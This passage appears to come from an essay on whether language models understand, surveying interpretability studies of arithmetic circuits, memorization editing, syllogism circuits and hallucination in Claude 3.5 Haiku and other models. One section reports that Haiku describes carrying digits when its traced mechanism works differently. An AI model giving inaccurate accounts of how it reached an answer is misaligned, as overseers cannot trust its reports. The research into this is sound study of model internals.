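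An ability theorist regards the ARC-AGI scores and the proof as part of understanding, not just signs of it. The remaining questions are about other abilities. An examiner could use the Riemann proof to test Claude for the abilities on Avigad's list, such as picking out the key step, and could ask further questions to check that it wasn't repeating a summary.

On a model-based account, the same results show that these models contain more than a lookup table, but not what else they contain. Either a compact procedure or a very large collection of partial rules could answer new questions correctly. More tests might make one of these more likely, but only examining the model's internals could show directly which it was using.

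Searle's Chinese room objection assumes that the room's answers are perfect, so neither a test score nor a proof could count against it.

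## What has been found inside language models

The most detailed evidence from inside language models concerns arithmetic. Sums are convenient to study because anyone can check the answers and researchers can try every pair of small numbers. But research groups that examined some of the same models have described their findings very differently.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a replacement network to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs using 30 million features, many of which respond to something recognizable. For a given prompt, they drew an attribution graph, a diagram of how features activate or suppress one another to produce a particular output token. The graph describes the replacement network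 rather than Haiku, so they tested its predictions by intervening on Haiku itself.

The graph for 36 + 59 contains two main routes. One estimates the size of the answer, using a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. The other works out the last digit, using a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, which activates a feature for sums that end in 5. Neither route is enough alone, but together they pick out 95, because the nearest alternatives that end in 5, 85 and 105, are further from 92.

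The estimate can therefore be off by up to four without affecting the answer. It also takes the place of carrying in the method children learn. A child who forgot to carry would get 85, which is too far from 92. Beckmann and Queloz mention another part of the mechanism that fixes the last two digits as 95, so the routes may overlap more than this description suggests.

Lindsey and colleagues call the feature for 6 and 9 a "lookup table" feature, because the model seems to have memorized the sums of single digits. This is different from memorizing the answer to 36 + 59. There are 10,000 ways to pair two numbers below 100 but only 100 ways to pair their last digits, so each entry in the table applies to 100 different sums. Children who learn column addition also memorize the sums of single digits, and people don't generally take this as a sign that they can't add.

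The same feature is active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In one academic reference, the model had to predict the year in which volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared. The first volume came out in 1960, so the answer is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The feature was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model predicted that a period of about 39 minutes starting at minute 6 would end at minute 45. This is good evidence of systematic rule use, because the model applies one operation in very different settings. The researchers did not work out what leads the model to add in these settings.

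When asked how it had got 95, Haiku answered that it had added 6 and 9, "carried the 1", and then added the tens. The graph for this longer conversation contained the same features as before, with no sign of the method it had described. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums from explanations in its training text, but learned to do them through a separate process that gave it no access to its own method.

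The model's explanation is a good account of why 36 + 59 is 95, but it misdescribes how the model got the answer. By Hills's standard, someone who understands can explain the reason in their own words, and an examiner applying that standard might give the explanation full marks. The mismatch is evidence against the model knowing how it adds, which is a separate question from whether it understands addition.

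### Waves or a bag of heuristics

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked at how three older or smaller models represent numbers: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They concluded that the models add with a version of the Clock algorithm, which researchers had first found in small networks trained on modular addition. On their account, a model represents a number *a* by its position on a line and on four circles:

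a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Here T is how far one counts to go once around the circle. On the circle with T = 10, for example, 36 is six tenths of the way around and 59 is nine tenths. Adding these gives one and a half turns, which ends at the position shared by all numbers ending in 5. On the circle with T = 100, the sum is at the position for 95, and the line helps distinguish 95 from 195. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this combination of a line and circles a helix.

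To test it, they patched the model's activity for the right first number into a run on a sum with the wrong first number, and measured how much the logit of the right answer rose. At the most effective layer of GPT-J, the real activity raised it by 8.34. An approximation built from the helix, which uses only nine quantities, raised it by 7.21, while a standard statistical summary of the activity with the same number of dimensions raised it by 6.13. Removing the helix from the model's activity damaged addition about as much as removing the activity altogether.

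In GPT-J, a few attention heads move the two numbers' helices to the end of the prompt. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and later MLPs convert it into logits. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how the MLPs combine two helices into one, though they suspect that the MLPs use trigonometric identities. They therefore have good evidence of what the model starts with and what it produces, but less evidence of the algorithm in between. For instance, a table of digit pairs like Haiku's would also map two positions on the T = 10 circle to the correct third position.

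Nikankin and colleagues had examined two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and concluded that no single algorithm produced the answers. They started from individual neurons rather than from the representation of numbers. For each of the four basic operations in Llama3-8B, they took the 200 most influential neurons in each of 16 layers and compared the arithmetic problems that activated each neuron with the problems that a simple rule would pick out. They matched 91% of the neurons to at least one type of heuristic, such as responding to answers within a certain range.

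The two descriptions can be true of the same neuron. A neuron that responds whenever a sum ends in 5 follows what Nikankin and colleagues call a heuristic, and its activity is also a wave that repeats every ten numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons rise and fall in this way, most often with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Neurons that look like a set of unrelated rules when researchers sort them one at a time may look more orderly when researchers examine the numbers the neurons operate on.

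Nikankin and colleagues describe the heuristics as an unordered collection, whereas on the Clock account they are parts of one plan. The evidence for a plan is fairly good for addition, but incomplete. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to the important neurons with values from their formula, GPT-J kept roughly three quarters of the performance it had with the real values. The helix for the sum mattered less in Llama3.1-8B than in the other models, and Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the Clock could be "one method of an ensemble". For three other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, the helix did worse than the standard statistical summary. Nikankin and colleagues' conclusion may therefore be more accurate for arithmetic as a whole than for addition.

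The models' mistakes do not show whether they add with an exact algorithm or a set of heuristics. GPT-J got 80.5% of sums of numbers below 100 right and Llama3.1-8B got 98.0%. An exact algorithm or a large enough set of heuristics would get them all right, and a noisy version of either would make errors. Nikankin and colleagues found that slightly more heuristic neurons applied to the problems Llama3-8B got wrong than to those it got right, but their combined support for the right answer was weaker. The researchers had expected the model to fail on problems to which too few heuristics applied.

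Both studies also used models that read a number such as 158 as one token. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that Gemma-2-9B reads each digit separately, so it must do something extra to combine them, and its mechanism could resemble the written method more closely.

GPT-J partly meets Beckmann and Queloz's requirement that principled understanding rest on a compact, general circuit. It represents each number with a few quantities and needs only about 1% of its neurons to complete 80% of the sums in a test. But it gets a fifth of such easy sums wrong, and nobody has shown how it carries out the central step. The modular addition networks, whose circuits gave nearly perfect answers, are a much clearer case.

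### Sorting weights by how widely a model uses them

Tracing the circuit for each task takes a lot of work. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to separate memorization from more general abilities without tracing circuits. Their method uses curvature, which measures how steeply a model's error rises when its weights change slightly. The error rises steeply in some directions, meaning combinations of changes to many weights, and hardly at all in others.

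A single memorized passage usually has high curvature in some direction, because a small change in that direction can stop the model from reproducing the exact words. But different passages depend on different directions. Suppose that each of a thousand passages has a curvature of 100 in its own direction and zero in the others. Averaged over all the passages, the curvature in any one of these directions is only 0.1. A direction in which every passage has a curvature of 1 averages 1, ten times as high. The directions that a model uses only to recite particular passages should therefore look flatter, on average, than those it uses for many kinds of text.

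Calculating the exact curvature for billions of weights is impractical, so Merullo and colleagues used an approximation that splits each grid of weights into simple components. The estimated curvature of a component is

λ × μ

where μ measures how strongly activity usually enters the layer along one direction, and λ measures how sensitive the model's error is to changes in the layer's output along another. They estimated these from about 20 million tokens of ordinary text. They then removed the flattest components from the MLPs in three layers of OLMo-2 7B, a language model whose training text is public, and measured what was left of its abilities.

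| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

Before the edit, the model could complete 99.9% of a set of memorized passages word for word. Afterwards it could complete 3.4% of them, and 16.1% of a separate set of historical quotations. A rival method, trained on examples of text to forget, left it able to complete 60% of the quotations. Merullo and colleagues also needed some memorized passages, to decide which layers to edit. Their edit made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

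The researchers ran a cleaner test on an image classifier, where they knew in advance which answers the network had memorized. They gave random labels to a tenth of its training images, so it could learn those labels only by memorizing them. After a similar edit, the network repeated 3.5% of the memorized labels, down from 81.6%, and gave the true label for 66.5% of those images, up from 10.5%. Removing flat components had uncovered a general ability that memorization was hiding.

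It is less clear why arithmetic suffered. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model used the same wording as the original model and correctly calculated 80 and 160, but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. It could still identify which numbers to add, but had lost some of its ability to add them.

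Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorized many sums, or that it may calculate them with precise machinery it uses for little else. Their method cannot distinguish these explanations because it measures how widely a model uses a component, not whether the component carries out a general procedure. Most text contains no sums, so even a perfect circuit for addition could look flat on average. The researchers acknowledge that the removed components might contain delicate structure like the helix, or narrow rules like those in a bag of heuristics.

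Someone could test this by making the same edit to GPT-J, where researchers have found a helix. If the edit destroyed the helix for the sum, the flat components would include parts of a procedure. If the helix survived and only certain sums failed, the flat components would be more likely to contain memorized answers or narrow rules.

The results for facts fit the idea that flatness reflects rare use. Accuracy changed little on common relations, such as that between a country and its largest city, but fell by 78% on the relation between companies and their chief executives. A model has to store both kinds of fact, so a small drop in accuracy doesn't show that it worked out the answer.

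High scores on logic also need careful interpretation. In an example that Merullo and colleagues present as improved reasoning, the model had to evaluate "False or not (True) and False". The original model answered "True", and the edited model correctly answered "False". But the edited model combined the terms in the wrong order and also took "False or not (True)" to be true. It got the right answer only because it applied "and False" last, which makes the result false regardless of the earlier steps. A score of 106% shows that the edit didn't damage the model's ability to get such answers right, but it doesn't show that the model reached them by sound steps.

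### Valid arguments with implausible conclusions

Logic offers a better-controlled way to separate a rule from what a model has learned about the world, because an argument's validity depends only on its form. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024) reports a three-stage circuit for syllogisms. Given "All A are B, all B are C, therefore all A are ...", the model first tends to repeat the end of the opening premise, which would give "B". It then suppresses B, the term the two premises share. Finally, attention heads move information about the correct term, C, to the end of the prompt.

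The first stage looks like crude repetition, but the later stages correct it, and the circuit as a whole uses the letters' positions rather than their meanings. The paper also found that the circuit was still necessary when everyday terms replaced the letters. This is evidence of a rule that the model can apply to different content, though other parts of the model may also help determine the answer.

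Beckmann and Queloz report that absurd content can still override the circuit, but their example does not isolate the effect very well. The absurd argument concludes that some apples are institutions, and the sensible one concludes that all apples are fruits, so the two differ in form as well as plausibility. A fairer comparison would change only the nouns.

*Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025) used steering, which means adjusting a model's activations in a chosen direction while it runs. This reduced the influence of plausibility on the models' judgements of validity and made those judgements more accurate. If a model judges form correctly once steering suppresses the effect of content, its earlier mistakes look more like failures of performance than a lack of competence. This is not conclusive, because researchers choose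 the adjustment and may supply some of what the model lacked.

People make the same kind of mistake, which psychologists call belief bias. They are more likely to accept a bad argument when its conclusion is believable, and to reject a good one when it isn't. We don't usually infer that they have no grasp of logic, but we might not ask them to check a proof whose conclusion they already believed.

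### Whether a mixture of mechanisms deserves less trust

Beckmann and Queloz call a language model a "motley mix" of mechanisms and compare it to a huge committee whose members differ greatly in expertise and mostly work alone. Training puts little limit on how many mechanisms a model can develop, so a memorized answer, a shortcut and a general circuit may all contribute to the same output. They argue that this weakens the grounds for trusting a model, because its past success does not show whether it relies on a few general principles or many shortcuts, and a cruder mechanism may override even a good circuit.

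The evidence that mechanisms inside language models vary in quality comes mainly from examples of particular circuits. A study by Merullo and colleagues has been cited as systematic evidence, but it shows instead that a model uses some components much more widely than others, and a narrowly used component can still be a good one.

Those examples suggest that a mixture of mechanisms can also be reliable. Haiku adds by combining a rough estimate with a rule for the last digit, and each makes up for the other's weaknesses. The network that Wu, Geiger and Millière trained to follow variables through a program kept an early shortcut but overrode it when the shortcut would have given the wrong answer. In the syllogism case, however, the cruder mechanism can determine the answer. Trust in a model should therefore depend on which mechanism determines its answer when they would give different ones.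 Researchers can often find out by testing the model on such inputs.

Haiku completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" partly by using features for Texas as an intermediate step. It also used a shortcut that skipped this step. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". The two-step route was therefore strong enough to determine the answer, whatever the shortcut contributed.

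Medical questions are a harder test because a model can reach a sensible answer through poor reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the case of a 45-year-old man with tiredness, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and it suggested asking about chest pain, which helps tell heart failure from a sudden blockage of blood to the heart. But the graph did not clearly show whether the model was comparing the two conditions or just associated heart problems with chest pain. This supports Beckmann and Queloz's point that a good answer does not show how the model produced it.

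Beckmann and Queloz anticipate the objection that we trust people even though people also combine rules with shortcuts. They answer that people can notice when a shortcut is misleading, override it, and look for a few principles that explain many facts. They regard the corresponding checks in language models as scattered and isolated.

One such check in Haiku affects whether it answers a question. Features that lead it to say it can't answer are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model correctly names Michael Jordan's sport and declines to answer about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. But when asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous one that he did not write. Features for familiar names were weakly active, and when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. The familiarity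 of the name had apparently led the model to answer without the information it needed.

People make that mistake too, for example when they confidently misattribute a quotation. Beckmann and Queloz are probably right that people have a more general ability to stop and reconsider, but examples from a small 2024 model can't show how often people use it compared with current models. Their argument has more force when nobody can check the result in time, as can happen with a diagnosis. By contrast, mathematicians can trust Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, however Claude found it, because Lean verified it.

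### How much of a model researchers can read

In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they had tried. They published only successful examples, which are not a fair sample of how the model works. They say that even in those cases they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Some of this difficulty comes from the replacement network. It does not reproduce Haiku's activity exactly, so each graph includes "error nodes", which stand for whatever the features missed and cannot be interpreted. The method also copies from Haiku which positions attend to which, without explaining why. If an important choice happens there, the graph will show its effects but not its cause. Some interventions needed activity well above the features' normal level, which suggests that the researchers had found only part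 of the mechanism. As with smaller networks, more than one explanation may fit the same behaviour.

Lindsey and colleagues used a replacement network because a single neuron typically has several seemingly unrelated functions. A neuron's function can still be interpretable on one kind of task. Nikankin and colleagues matched most of the important arithmetic neurons to simple rules, but they only examined what activated those neurons on arithmetic problems, so the same neurons may do something else in other text.

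Even for arithmetic, examining the neurons has not been enough to explain the model, because researchers still dispute whether those neurons form an algorithm. Knowing what every neuron does would be very useful, but researchers would still have to find out how the neurons work together.

### From sums to research mathematics

The calculations that researchers have traced in GPT-J (2021) and Claude 3.5 Haiku (2024) take only a few steps. By 2026, language models were helping to prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. In a November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what researchers know about how they do it. They warn that the gap may widen as models grow.

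An attribution graph explains the choice of one token. The shorter version of the Riemann proof has 76,000 lines, so explaining it would take at least 76,000 graphs. Explaining the reasoning and failed attempts that led to it would take many more. An explanation of how Haiku adds 36 and 59 also doesn't show how a later model chooses which intermediate result to aim for, even if both models add in the same way.

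But researchers could learn something important about a proof without tracing all of it. Lindsey and colleagues did this on a small scale with rhyme. Haiku completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model had written any of that line, and changing them at that point changed how likely the line was to end in "rabbit". The researchers found such planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

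A similar experiment on a model doing mathematics would look for features that represent an intermediate result before the model starts to prove it. If replacing those features made the model work toward a different result and choose steps that lead there, the model would be using a representation of the proof's strategy. Gupta and Pruthi doubt that a world model could provide such a representation.
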